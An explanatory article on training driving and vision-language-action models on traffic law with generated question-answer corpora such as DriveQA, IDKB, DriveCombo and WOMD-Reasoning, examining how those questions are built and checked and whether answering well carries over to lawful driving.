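# Teaching driving models the traffic code with generated questions and answers, and whether they then drive by it

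## What it means to teach a driving model the traffic code

The traffic code is the set of laws and official rules that govern driving in one jurisdiction. A driving model is any learned model that predicts how road users will move, chooses a manoeuvre or plans a path. Over the past few years, researchers have tried to teach driving models the traffic code with question-answer corpora, which are large sets of questions with correct answers, much like the theory test for learner drivers. The questions come from driving handbooks, statutes, and recorded or simulated traffic scenes. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that answers such questions correctly also drives lawfully in new situations or has only learned to answer the questions.

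### What the models take in and put out

A motion predictor forecasts where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. *Injecting Knowledge in Data-driven Vehicle Trajectory Predictors* (Bahari, Nejjar and Alahi, 2021) describes a typical one. It takes an image of the scene and the past positions of the vehicle and its neighbours, and outputs the vehicle's future positions, each with a margin of uncertainty. Its inputs and outputs contain no text, so it can't be tested with written questions about the traffic code.

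A planner uses information about the surroundings, the car's speed and the route to produce the path its car should follow. In older self-driving systems, the planner comes after separate components that detect objects and predict their motion, and engineers write many of the rules by hand. In their survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that hand-written rules adapt badly to unusual scenes and that errors in early components grow as they pass through later ones. Newer planners learn to produce the path directly from camera images.

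A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It can answer a question about who goes first at a junction in a photograph, but its output does not control a car. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that also outputs a trajectory or control commands. Hu and colleagues write it as a = H(F(x)). The input at one moment, x, consists of images from perhaps six to eight cameras, sometimes laser scans, the car's speed and steering angle, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". The vision-language model, F, condenses this input into an internal representation, which the action head, H, converts into the action, a. The action may be a list of future positions, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. In some designs, H is the part of the model that generates text, and it writes the path as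 words and numbers. In others, H is a separate network, or the vision-language model's output only guides a planner that computes the path.

*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker Qualcomm, uses a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters. The model receives five front-camera frames covering half a second, the car's own motion over the past 1.6 seconds, a map and goal points. It outputs a path for the next five seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, and no text.

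### Why recorded driving teaches rules poorly

Most end-to-end planners and vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Engineers record expert driving and train the model to plan a path close to the recorded one. The method scales well because every kilometre driven is training material, but it teaches the model little about the traffic code.

Part of the reason is that training usually minimises an average error over all recorded frames, and most frames show a car cruising in its lane. The red lights and stop lines are in the frames with braking, but hard braking takes up about 1.5% of frames in the data that Sudhakar and colleagues use, and pulling away from rest about 2.8%. If 15 of 1,000 frames show hard braking, bringing the model's path one centimetre closer to the recording on each of the other 985 lowers the average error more than bringing it 60 centimetres closer on all 15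 braking frames.

Rare signs and awkward right-of-way cases are scarcer still. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, point out that licence tests cover such cases, which "seldom appear in collected driving data". However, Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, found that the recording car stopped at a four-way stop in 29,682 of 526,731 nine-second segments of driving data from Waymo, the US robotaxi company. That is more than one in twenty, so American logs will give a model plenty of examples of stop signs. Information about who had priority is scarce. The extracted records contain the car's motion and the positions of the signs, but don't show whether another car arrived at the same moment. The recording car is also one of Waymo's automated vehicles, so a model that imitates it copies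 how another machine handles the stop.

A second weakness, which more data would not fix, is that a recorded path doesn't show why the car moved as it did. A car that stops at a line may have stopped for a red light, a pedestrian or the queue ahead, and the path looks much the same in each case. Sudhakar and colleagues note that training on trajectories alone does not identify the traffic light or stop line that made the action correct. The model has to infer the cause from whatever tends to accompany it. Logs also don't include forbidden alternatives labeled as forbidden.

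Finally, a log shows what drivers did, which often differs from what the law required. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, measured this in Waymo recordings from six US cities. Excluding slow and parked vehicles, they found that drivers strictly kept the speed limit a little over 60% of the time, and that just over half of drivers kept a three-second gap to the vehicle ahead. Most deviations were small. Behaviour at junctions can be worse. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SinD 2.0*, used drones to film six signalised intersections in four Chinese cities and report a red-light-running rate of 18.06% for motor vehicles at one site in Chongqing. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because their labels come from an automatic procedure that matches paths to maps and signal timings, and a large manual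 check is still to come.

Bogdoll and colleagues argue that an automated car that ignores this rule-bending can disturb the flow of traffic and that such cars need to know how people actually behave, and they do not treat all of it as a defect. They may well be right about slight speeding. But a designer who wants a car to bend a rule on purpose needs a model that represents the rule separately from drivers' habits, and a model trained only by imitation learns just the habits.

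### The theory test as a remedy

People learn the traffic code by reading a handbook and sitting a theory test, and then they practise on the road. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?*, propose the same order for models. In their view, a model trained only on driving decisions picks up the rules implicitly and ends up unreliable. Their corpus, IDKB, combines handbooks, test questions and simulated road scenes. DriveQA, by Wei and colleagues, is modelled on the US licence test.

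Training on generated questions and answers lets researchers choose how often a rule appears, regardless of how often it comes up on the road. A fleet of recording cars might encounter a particular sign only once a year, but the sign is still in the handbook, and a researcher can write one question about it or a thousand. The answer also contains an explicit statement of the rule, which a recorded driving path does not.

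Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of writing the questions. A multiple-choice question needs a stem, a correct option, several distractors (wrong options plausible enough to tempt someone who does not know the rule) and preferably an explanation. A language model can draft all of these from a handbook page or a description of a scene. In an early case, *Driving with LLMs* (Chen, Sinavski and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 160,000 question-answer pairs about 10,000 driving scenarios, or sixteen for each. Researchers then use such a corpus to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on specialised data.

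Researchers who teach a driving model the traffic code through questions and answers hope that practice at answering will also improve its driving. This is called transfer, an improvement on one task caused by training on a different one. We take some transfer for granted in human learners, since the same person reads the handbook and steers the car. The assumption is much weaker for a driving model, because it may produce its answers and its path through different outputs, and training on theory questions corrects only the answers.

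### Stating, applying and acting on a rule

It therefore helps to distinguish three abilities, which one ordinary situation can illustrate. Two cars on adjacent roads reach an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, at the same time, and both drivers intend to go straight. In the United States the car on the left must yield. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, teaches this as a fallback for when two cars arrive together; otherwise, the first to stop is the first to go. In California the tie rule is in subdivision (c) of *Vehicle Code section 21800*, as reproduced by Public.Law. Learners using the California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook* have to combine two passages. The tie rule appears under junctions without signs, where it also covers pedestrians and cyclists, and the instruction for four-way stops is to stop first and "proceed as above".

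If the model's car comes from the south and another car comes from the east, the other car is on the right, so the model's car has to wait.

| Ability | What the model receives | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | A question in words: two cars reach an all-way stop together from adjacent roads; which one yields? | "The car on the left." | The model picks the car on the right, or borrows a rule for another case, such as straight traffic going before a left turn |
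| Applying it to a scene | Camera images of this junction and the question of who goes first | The model places the other car on its right and answers that the other car goes first | The model recites the rule correctly but puts the other car on the wrong side, or sees a tie where one car clearly stopped first |
| Acting on it | Camera images, speed and route, with no question | The path stops at the line, stays there until the other car has cleared the junction, then continues | The path enters the junction ahead of the other car, whatever the model would have answered |

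Stating is the easiest of the three to test and to fake, since a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Adding a picture does not necessarily make the test harder. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of region-specific driving questions, includes a question about which intersection control is especially common in the country shown. The correct answer is the all-way stop, but by one model's description, the photograph shows a junction with traffic lights and no visible stop signs. To answer, a model needs to recognise the United States and recall a fact about it. The question still tests stating, because the model does not have to decide who yields to whom.

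Applying the rule takes information that its wording leaves out. The model must establish that every approach has a stop sign, although the signs on the other roads face away from its camera. If the crossing road has none, a different rule applies, and driving as if the other car will stop could cause a collision. The model must also determine who arrived first, which a single photograph cannot show. Even RedLight-VLA's half-second of video would not show it once both cars have been standing for a second or two. A wrong answer at this level may therefore result from missing evidence, even if the model has learned the rule.

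Compliance means driving that breaks no applicable traffic rule, judged by the path driven rather than the answer given. A motion predictor or a planner without any language can comply, and a model that states the rule flawlessly can fail to. Compliance in one scene is weak evidence that the model uses the rule. At our junction, a timid model that waits for every car it sees will yield correctly. Moving the other car to the left and changing nothing else would catch this, because the model's car then has priority and a model that follows the rule should go. Continuing to wait would break no law (NHTSA itself tells drivers to let others go when in doubt), but it would show that the earlier success didn't depend on which side the other car was on. Sudhakar and colleagues describe another failure in imitation-trained models, where the car stops well and then does not set off again.

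### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers test a model's driving in two main ways. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with a recorded one. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines it as a test in which the environment gives no feedback. The usual score is the L2 error, the distance in metres between planned and recorded positions at set times. In a closed-loop test the model drives in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark on highway work zones, describes a simulator that reacts to the model's own path instead of a logged one. (Usage varies: in *SinD 2.0* "open-loop" refers to a model that drives among replayed traffic.) At the all-way stop, if the recorded driver waited three seconds and the model plans to wait five, its L2 error rises although both are lawful.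 If the recorded driver pushed in, the lawful plan scores worse than the unlawful one. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this penalty on valid alternatives as one structural reason why the two kinds of test disagree. Another is that an open-loop test keeps the model in situations that the human driver created. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a model that imitates human driving compounds its errors once it strays from those situations. Only a closed-loop test lets it stray. But closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics and on how its other cars behave. *LaWanle* avoids benchmarks built on CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, because models can overfit to its game-engine images and small stock of scripted scenes. Many closed-loop benchmarks also report one score for a whole route, which can easily hide a single failure to yield.

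## Generating questions from handbooks and traffic laws

Researchers usually generate questions about the traffic code from the documents that learner drivers study. For the text part of DriveQA, Wei and colleagues gathered 51 official handbooks, one from each US state and Washington, D.C. For IDKB, Lu and colleagues collected 206 handbooks and traffic laws from 15 countries, 23,847 pages in all, together with questions from those countries' driving tests. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses manuals and traffic codes from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. Its corpus has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions, many of which test two or more rules at once.

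### From pages to text

Lu and colleagues used software to find the blocks of text and pictures on each page, then read the text with optical character recognition. An algorithm put the blocks in reading order, which matters for legal text because an exception printed in a box beside a rule can easily be separated from it. A filter removed duplicates and irrelevant material.

Of the 1,016,956 entries in IDKB, 5.0% are handbook text with almost no rewriting. The question gives a subtitle, such as "Pedestrian crossings" from an Australian handbook, and asks for the content under it. The answer is the handbook's own passage. Another 11.1% are questions about road signs in simulated scenes, and 84.0%, or roughly 854,000, come from driving tests.

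The driving-test part is so large because Lu and colleagues expanded it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They split each exam question into its stem, options and explanation, had GPT-4o write three new versions of each part, and put the parts back together. The corpus therefore has a million entries but covers far fewer distinct exam questions, and the rewording adds no new rules. Because the questions come from real exams, the answers don't depend on a language model's reading of the law, but the wording can still suffer in the process. In one English-language item from Korea, the test-taker has to pick the two safest ways to drive in a pictured situation, and one of the options is "Vehicles making a left turn ahead proceed without caution", which is not something the driver can choose to do.

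### Splitting and pairing rules

A statute often packs several conditions and duties into one sentence. Ma and colleagues therefore begin by splitting such sentences into atomic rules, each of which ties one situation to one permitted, required or forbidden action. A language model proposes the split and people verify it. The part of the pipeline that then organises the rules is called the Rule Crafter. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*, print the prompt for it, which asks a model to restate each rule in the form "When [condition], the driver may / must / must not [action]" and to attach labels. In their notation a rule is r = (c, b, a, n):

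- c is the content of the rule.
- b is the type of trigger. It is static if a sign, a marking, the type of road or another fixed condition triggers the rule, and dynamic if other road users or changing traffic do.
- a is the action, such as overtaking, turning left, changing lanes, yielding or switching on the fog lights.
- n is the norm type: permissive, obligatory or forbidden.

The Rule Crafter then pairs rules j and k from the same country only if they have the same action (a_j = a_k). A pair's difficulty depends on whether its triggers are both static, both dynamic or mixed, and on whether its norms conflict. Norms count as conflicting only if one is obligatory and the other forbidden, or {n_j, n_k} = {obligatory, forbidden}. Single rules are Level 1, and pairs receive the following levels.

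| | Both triggers static | Both triggers dynamic | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms compatible | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| One rule obliges, the other forbids | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 5 |

A permission and a prohibition count as compatible. One of the Level 4 examples pairs a rule that a driver may turn right on a green arrow with a rule that a driver must not turn right if this would impede through traffic from the left. A driver who waits obeys both, because the first rule allows the turn but doesn't require it. Two rules are incompatible when one requires an action and the other forbids it, since a driver cannot obey both.

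Speed limits need separate treatment because two obligations can contradict each other. The Rule Crafter turns each limit into a range of allowed speeds and checks whether the ranges overlap. A 70 km/h maximum on an unmarked road gives the range 0 to 70, and a 30 km/h maximum in thick fog gives 0 to 30. These ranges overlap, so the norms are compatible, and because both triggers are static, the pair is Level 2. A 110 km/h minimum on an expressway has no allowed speed in common with the fog limit, so that pair is Level 5.

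A language model first checks whether the two situations in each pair can occur at the same place and time, and outputs 1 if they can and 0 if they can't. Fog and an icy road can occur together, so that pair passes. A rule for ramps where signs permit merging can't be paired with a rule for ramps with a "No Merging" sign, because the same ramp cannot have both signs.

Pairing rules by action keeps the number of combinations manageable, but it misses some conflicts. "Pull over" and "temporary parking" are separate actions in the list, so the Rule Crafter would never pair a duty to pull over for an ambulance with a ban on stopping in the same place, even though a driver could easily face both.

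### A conflict worked through by hand

One Level 5 example starts from two rules about changing lanes. The first forbids changing lanes across a solid line, and the second requires changing lanes when a crash or temporary traffic control alters the permitted direction of travel. The definitions in the prompt give the following labels.

| Label | Solid-line rule | Crash rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (b) | Static: a road marking | Dynamic: a change in the traffic |
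| Action (a) | Lane change | Lane change |
| Norm (n) | Forbidden | Obligatory |

The actions match, so the rules form a pair. One trigger is static and the other is dynamic, so the pair would be Level 4 if the norms were compatible. It is Level 5 because one rule forbids what the other requires. The pair also passes the check that both situations can occur at once, since a crash can happen next to a solid line.

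In the generated scene, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane, two-way road with a solid line to its left. Two crashed vehicles surrounded by traffic cones block the lane completely, and there is no oncoming traffic. The options are to stay in the lane and wait, turn around, cross the solid line to pass the crash, or stop immediately. Waiting obeys the solid-line rule but breaks the crash rule, and crossing the line does the opposite.

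Ma and colleagues decide such cases by a fixed order of priority, from highest to lowest: pedestrian safety, making way for emergency vehicles, the commands of people directing traffic on site, traffic lights, traffic signs, road markings, right of way between road users, defensive driving, and emergency exceptions. The solid line is a road marking, so it ranks sixth. The car should cross it if the cones count as on-site command, which would rank the crash rule third, but should wait if going around a crash counts as an emergency exception, which would rank that rule ninth. The order therefore settles the conflict only after each rule has been assigned to a class. Since none of the four labels includes the class, the language model that writes the question has to decide it.

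Another Level 5 example shows that the order can point to a bad answer. A driver who needs to turn right must move into the right-turn lane, but must not force a way in or change lanes if this would hinder other vehicles. The car is in a through lane, and closely spaced cars are moving along the turn lane. Signs and markings designate that lane, and both rank above right of way, so a literal reading of the order favours changing lanes. Three options do this: forcing the way in, merging quickly and speeding up to cut in. The sensible choice is to stay in the current lane and take another route. This obeys both rules, because only a driver who is going to turn has to enter the turn lane. The formula produces a conflict here because the label "obligatory" omits the condition attached to the duty.

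The order also has a narrow legal basis. Ma and colleagues cite only Chinese legislation for it, but their questions cover five countries.

### Writing the question and its wrong options

Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar first wrote 1,000 varied questions by hand for DriveQA, according to *Supplementary Material for Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*. They gave these to GPT-4o as examples, with the handbooks as context, and asked it for multiple-choice questions, each with a correct answer and a brief explanation. The prompt lists a dozen topics to cover, from parking to alcohol.

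The sample question in that prompt shows how easily the options can give the answer away. It asks what a driver should do when planning to pass another vehicle. Three options begin with "Assume": that the other driver will let you pass, that there is nothing in your blind spot, and that there is no car behind you. The correct one begins with "Do not assume", so someone who has never read a handbook could pick it out. GPT-4o was told to follow the format of this example.

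DriveCombo's prompt is meant to prevent such shortcuts. DriveCombo prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, to write a scene description, a question stem, four options, the logic of the design, the correct answer and an explanation. The options should be close in meaning, the scene should imply the condition that triggers the rule without naming it, and the safest option should not automatically be the correct one. Otherwise, a model that always chose the most cautious action would do well without knowing any rules.

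Questions about all-way stops show how much the distractors matter. A weak question on the tie rule might read: "Two cars reach an all-way stop at the same time. What should you do?"

- A. Speed up so that you get through first.
- B. Yield to the car on your right.
- C. Sound your horn and keep going.
- D. Drive through without stopping.

The answer is B, but the question doesn't test the tie rule, because B is the only option that isn't reckless. If the writer changed "right" to "left", B would state the rule wrongly, but a model that didn't know the rule would still choose it.

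A stronger question describes the cars' positions, and each of its wrong answers matches a particular mistake: "All four approaches to a junction in California have stop signs. You are heading north and stop at the line, intending to go straight. At the same moment, a car heading west stops at its line, signalling a left turn. No one else is there. Who goes first?"

| Option | What choosing it would indicate |
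|---|---|
| A. You, because the other driver is turning left | The model applies the rule that a left-turning driver yields to oncoming traffic, but this car comes from the side |
| B. You, because the other car is on your left | The model knows the tie rule but puts the car on the wrong side |
| C. The other driver, because that car is on your right | Correct |
| D. Neither has priority, because both have stopped | The model thinks a stop sign requires only a stop |

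To answer, a model has to work out that a westbound car comes from the east, so it is on the northbound driver's right. The word "California" specifies which law applies, and "at the same moment" rules out the answer that whoever stopped first should go. In a companion question, the other car would head east and the northbound driver would go first, which would again detect a model that always yields.

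Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.96% to 78.91% on a set of 1,249 difficult text questions, and that the accuracy of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, fell from 55.89% to 39.87%. The wrong options don't necessarily explain the whole drop, because these questions may be harder in other ways too. The result for pictures of road signs is easier to interpret. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.10% to 79.40% when the wrong options came from the same category of sign as the right one. Part of a high score on an ordinary multiple-choice test may therefore come from ruling out bad options.

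Making questions harder can also make them unfair. In one of DriveCombo's Level 1 examples, a car follows another that is doing 20 km/h on a two-lane road with a dashed centre line and no oncoming traffic. The question is "What should the car do?", and the options include staying behind and overtaking. The underlying rule permits overtaking but does not require it, so at least these two options are lawful. A model trained on such questions could learn to treat permitted actions as required.

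### Checking the answers

The three groups check their questions in different ways. Wei and colleagues had people compare GPT-4o's drafts with the handbooks in several rounds and discard ambiguous or inconsistent questions, which left 26,143. Lu and colleagues first ran a program that removes entries with very short text or very low-resolution images, then reviewed the rest by hand. Their account of this process doesn't include a rejection rate.

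Ma and colleagues use models for most of the checking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judge whether a question has exactly one correct answer, accurately reflects the rules it is based on and has plausible distractors. The pipeline accepts a question only if all three approve it, and otherwise has it rewritten. Human experts then check a random 5% of the accepted questions, which would be about 3,500 of 70,000.

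Requiring three votes protects well against mistakes that the models make independently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft questions have the wrong option marked correct, and each checker misses one in five of these errors. If the misses are independent, all three checkers miss the same error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases, so about one bad question gets through, compared with 20 if all three always miss the same errors.

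The models that check the questions may well share blind spots, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both writes the questions and checks them. The checking prompt printed by Ma and colleagues includes the finished question and Claude's explanation and design notes, but not the original rule. If Claude has misread the rule, the other two models therefore receive the misreading as if it were the law. Rejected questions are also rewritten until a version passes, which gives a question based on a misread rule several chances to be accepted.

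The three checkers also do poorly on the hardest questions. When Ma and colleagues tested them on Level 5 questions, each got only 43% to 44% right from images and about 47% from text descriptions. Judging an answer that comes with an explanation is easier than finding one, and newer models may do better at both. But these three models usually get such questions wrong, so their approval is weak evidence that the marked answer is right.

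The labels from the earlier stage get a looser check. The same three models score each output between 0 and 1, and a person reviews it only if the average is below 0.6. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, so a serious mistake that only one model detects can go without human review.

Some of the examples Ma and colleagues print have visible faults. One Level 2 question asks for the maximum speed based on two rules, one for roads without speed signs or lane markings and one for fog, but the scene description mentions no fog and the road has markings. A Level 4 scene has a car coming the other way on a one-way road. In the prompt that teaches Claude to write Level 1 questions, the model answer to a question about an approaching ambulance is option B, keeping speed and lane, but the explanation below it gives option A, pulling over, as correct. This may be a slip in the printed version,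 but if the prompt ran as printed, the first example Claude was given had the wrong answer.

None of this gives an error rate, and Ma and colleagues don't report how many questions the experts rejected in the 5% sample. The closest substitute is a test of 30 human drivers, who answered 100 random questions from each level and scored above 98%. If every disagreement came from a wrongly marked answer, the error rate in that sample would be below 2%. But with only 100 questions per level, two bad ones would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7% at that level. The score is also surprisingly high for Level 5, where the writer is prompted to put scenes in a "borderline condition" and the law comes from five countries. Ma and colleagues don't say where the drivers were licensed or whether they could consult the rules.

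Wei and colleagues write that people can score 100% on DriveQA once trained. GPT-4o, which drafted the questions, later matched the marked answer on 91.96% of the test questions when given handbook passages. Some of the remaining 8% will be GPT-4o's mistakes and others will be faults in the questions, so 8% is at best a rough upper limit on the share of marked answers in the corpus that are wrong.

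### Lost conditions and missing places

The methods described so far can also turn a correct rule into a wrong one. DriveCombo prompts Claude to use only one condition when a rule has several. Its example is a ban on changing lanes in darkness, rain or fog, "or when visibility is poor and the safe distance cannot be ...", from which Claude might choose rain. This could mean that rain alone is enough to ban lane changes, or that the ban applies in any of these conditions only when the driver cannot confirm a safe distance. If the second reading is right, a question based on rain alone teaches a ban that doesn't exist.

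A similar problem affects the right-of-way rules that Wei and colleagues use to answer DriveQA's picture questions. One rule gives priority to the vehicle that arrived first, while another makes a left-turning vehicle yield to oncoming traffic "even if it arrives first". Neither rule specifies a kind of junction, so at an all-way stop, a driver who stops first and wants to turn left should go under one rule and wait under the other. NHTSA's advice that the first to stop is the first to go supports going. The conflict doesn't arise when all the cars in a question arrive together, as they do in the published examples, but it would affect any question about a driver who arrives early.

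Sorting the questions by topic helps show where such problems are likely. Wei and colleagues used BERT, an older language model from Google, to turn each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions with similar meanings. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the questions into 19 classes, named the classes with the help of automatically extracted keywords, and checked the questions that fitted their class least well. The classes form five larger groups: basic safety (8,259 questions), special cases (5,361), lane rules (4,747), emergencies (4,030) and road signs (3,746).

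Required distances and drink-driving law are two of the smallest classes. Each makes up 4.3% of the basic-safety group, or about 355 questions, which is roughly seven for each of the 51 handbooks. States also differ on these topics. Utah, for example, sets the blood-alcohol limit for drivers at 0.05%, while most states use 0.08%. Each DriveQA question is labeled with its state, but the prompt that Wei and colleagues use for testing refers only to "a US driver's license test". Unless the question names the state, the model has no information about which limit is correct, so it can answer wrongly even if it has learned both. GPT-4o scored only 76.72% on speed and distance limits, and the missing state names may explain some of its errors.

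Both international corpora record the country. IDKB's sign questions open with phrases such as "Assume you are driving a car in America", which is enough for most signs but leaves out the state. Ma and colleagues build a separate set of rules for each country and write that every question prompt names the jurisdiction, but the test prompt they print has fields only for the scene, the question and the options, and the printed scenes don't name a country. Their American rules are all in one set, and the labels don't record which state a rule comes from.

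## Generating rule questions from driving scenes

A written question about the traffic code states the facts that decide which rule applies. On the road, a driving model has to find those facts itself in its camera images, so questions that test this ability need a driving scene as well as text.

DriveQA gives a rough idea of how much harder these questions are. GPT-4o correctly answered 97.27% of the written questions about right of way and lane choice at intersections when it had handbook passages to consult. It scored between 50.52% and 60.36% on pictures of intersections, depending on the junction and the camera position. The written and pictured questions differ in content, so the need to read a picture may not explain the whole gap. For a closer comparison, Ma and colleagues gave 14 models the same DriveCombo questions twice, once with images and once with a written description of the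 scene. Every model did better with the description at every level of difficulty, by about 2 to 7 percentage points. They attribute this to weak visual understanding, but some images may also fail to show what the description states.

Researchers generate questions about driving scenes either by starting from a traffic rule and building a scene where it applies, or by starting from a recorded scene and working out which rules apply.

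### From a rule to a scene

Wei and colleagues made most of DriveQA's picture questions in the CARLA simulator. CARLA lacks most traffic signs, so they added 3D models of 220 American ones. A program places a sign in the simulated town, positions a car and records the view from the car's camera. It can repeat this at another distance, from another angle, in different weather or at night. Since the program places the sign, the correct label is already known and nobody has to add it by hand.

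For right-of-way questions, the program finds the intersections in CARLA's maps and puts cars at random on the roads leading into them. The cars have different colours so that a question can refer to each one. Scripts encode the traffic rules. The CARLA scenes and some annotated street photographs from Mapillary, a crowdsourced collection, give about 448,000 questions on 68,000 images.

In the published examples, the cars all arrive together, so these questions can test who goes first in a tie but not the rule that the first driver to stop goes first. Some images show the junction from above, a view that a car's camera doesn't have. GPT-4o scored higher on these than on images from a driver's viewpoint, with 59.14% against 50.52% at crossroads and 60.36% against 55.09% at T-junctions. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out positions from a driver's viewpoint, although GPT-4o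 still got about four in ten questions wrong when it saw the junction from above.

DriveCombo's scenes also come from CARLA, but they contain movement, and one scene may have to trigger several rules at once. The Rule Crafter supplies the rules, and a second part of the pipeline, the Scene Weaver, turns them into images:

1. A language model writes a scene description, s, that is meant to trigger the rules.
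2. A language model converts s into a structured scene, d = {E, L, W}. E lists the entities, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. L gives their relations, such as "ahead" or "left of", and W gives the weather, the time of day and the type of road.
3. A program places the contents of d on CARLA's roads, works out a path for each road user and writes an OpenSCENARIO file, a standard format for scenarios that a simulator can run.
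4. CARLA runs the file, and a camera at the front of the model's car records four frames.

Details can change between a scene's written description, its structured version and its executable file, as in one scene that Ma and colleagues print at all three stages. In the written description, the car is in the leftmost of three lanes on a city road and must be in the rightmost lane to exit at an intersection 200 metres ahead. The structured version keeps the right turn but leaves out the number of lanes, the car's own lane and the 200 metres. It also adds a traffic light and a solid line. In the executable file, three cars that the structured version places to the right of the model's car have names that mark them as cross traffic.

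The solid line is the most serious of these changes because the scene is about changing lanes, and one of DriveCombo's own rules forbids doing so across a solid line. A question written from the description could therefore have a different correct answer when paired with images rendered from the file.

The pipeline partly guards against this. In step 3, software checks that positions are legal and that cars don't overlap, and it picks new positions if necessary. Three language models also score the scene description and the structured scene, but they do not score the frames, so a fault that first appears in the images can get past these checks. In the printed question about an ambulance, for example, the ambulance approaches from behind, where a forward-facing camera would not see it, and a frame can't convey its siren. For rule conflicts, the prompt even asks the writer to describe how the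 car's sensors behave instead of stating that visibility is poor, and sensor readings are hard to show in an image.

Such faults may still be uncommon. The human drivers scored over 98%, which would be unlikely if the frames often left out the deciding fact. This assumes the drivers worked from the frames and not from the descriptions.

### From a recorded scene to a rule

In *WOMD-Reasoning*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) use real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded tracks of road users and detailed road maps but no raw camera images. They selected about 63,000 scenes labeled in the dataset as containing a significant interaction.

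GPT-4 makes poor use of raw coordinates, so a program first describes each scene in sentences, from the viewpoint of one car, called the ego car. In the printed example, the ego car is in the rightmost of three lanes at a four-way intersection, travelling at 8 metres per second and accelerating. Its light is red, and a crosswalk is 3 metres ahead. Another vehicle is crossing the intersection at 6 metres per second, and a third is standing still 11 metres to the right. The prompt tells GPT-4 that anything missing from the description doesn't exist, so GPT-4 can use only the details the program includes.

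GPT-4 then writes questions and answers in a fixed order, beginning with facts about the map, the ego car and the other road users. Next, it writes one question for each road user about how that road user will interact with the ego car. If the road user is a vehicle close to the ego car and a traffic rule or signal governs them, GPT-4 uses the rules to determine who yields. If the road user is a pedestrian whose path conflicts with the ego car's, the ego car should generally yield. In all other cases, GPT-4 looks for a familiar pattern, such as following or overtaking. The last question is about the ego car's intended action.

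This produced 2.94 million questions, about 46 per scene, for around $12,750, or less than half a cent each. Two-thirds of them are about simple facts, such as other road users' speed or position. Another 409,000, or 14%, are about interactions and intentions, including right of way. The printed prompts contain no text from a statute or handbook, and the printed scene description doesn't name a state, so GPT-4 seems to rely on whatever it learned about American traffic law in training.

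Four people judged 1,610 of the answers and found 92% correct overall and 87.5% correct for intentions. The second figure is less certain, because the sample contained only about 35 questions about intentions if it had the same mix as the corpus. The judging was also lenient by design, since an answer counted as correct if it included the right main point. In an earlier, smaller check, three judges ignored minor errors in numbers and found that answers about the map were the weakest, at 80.7% correct. Errors about the map can lead to errors about the rules. For example, a missing stop sign changes who has to yield.

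### What the driver did and what the law required

The appendix to WOMD-Reasoning shows that the answers about interactions use information about the future. The program describes the present scene and then where everyone will be three seconds later. Under the prompt's instructions, GPT-4 must not use the later description for factual questions. But it must use both moments for questions about interactions, and consider the time between them for questions about intentions.

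Three seconds after the moment in the printed example, the ego car is 13 metres further on and has slowed to 3 metres per second. It has therefore passed the crosswalk that was 3 metres ahead of it when its light was red. The light may have turned green, or the driver may have begun a right turn on red or run the light. The description gives the state of the light only for the first moment, so it's impossible to tell which happened. GPT-4 still has to write an answer about what the car intends to do, and the safest answer is to describe what it actually did next.

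The description also omits past events, so GPT-4 has no information about which car stopped first at an all-way stop. Suppose two cars are stopped at their stop lines on adjacent roads, and three seconds later the other car is in the junction while the ego car has not moved. GPT-4 would probably write that the ego car yields because of the stop signs, but at least four different histories fit this description.

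| What happened earlier | Who had priority | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| The other car stopped first | The other car | The ego car yields |
| Both stopped together, with the other car on the right | The other car | The ego car yields |
| The ego car stopped first, and the other driver pushed in | The ego car | The ego car yields |
| The ego car stopped first, and its driver waved the other through | The ego car | The ego car yields |

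The label correctly describes what happened in all four cases, but the law required the ego car to wait only in the first two. A label in this corpus may therefore record that a driver yielded even though the law didn't require it. The label also gives the stop signs as the reason, so a description of what the driver did looks like a statement of the law.

One of the human-written examples that showed GPT-4 how to answer has a similar weakness. The ego car is in an intersection, one metre from a stop sign, moving at 6 metres per second and accelerating. According to the example answer, the car "has already stopped and started afterwards", but the printed description of the car doesn't show that it ever stopped. The answer rests on the assumption that the driver obeyed the law, and GPT-4 may well have learned from it to make the same assumption elsewhere.

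Li and colleagues don't report how often the recorded behaviour differed from what the law required. The two probably agree in many scenes, since most drivers wait at red lights. The human check doesn't measure this either, because the judges compared the answers with their own reading of the traffic data. An accurate statement that a driver went first could pass even if that driver should have waited.

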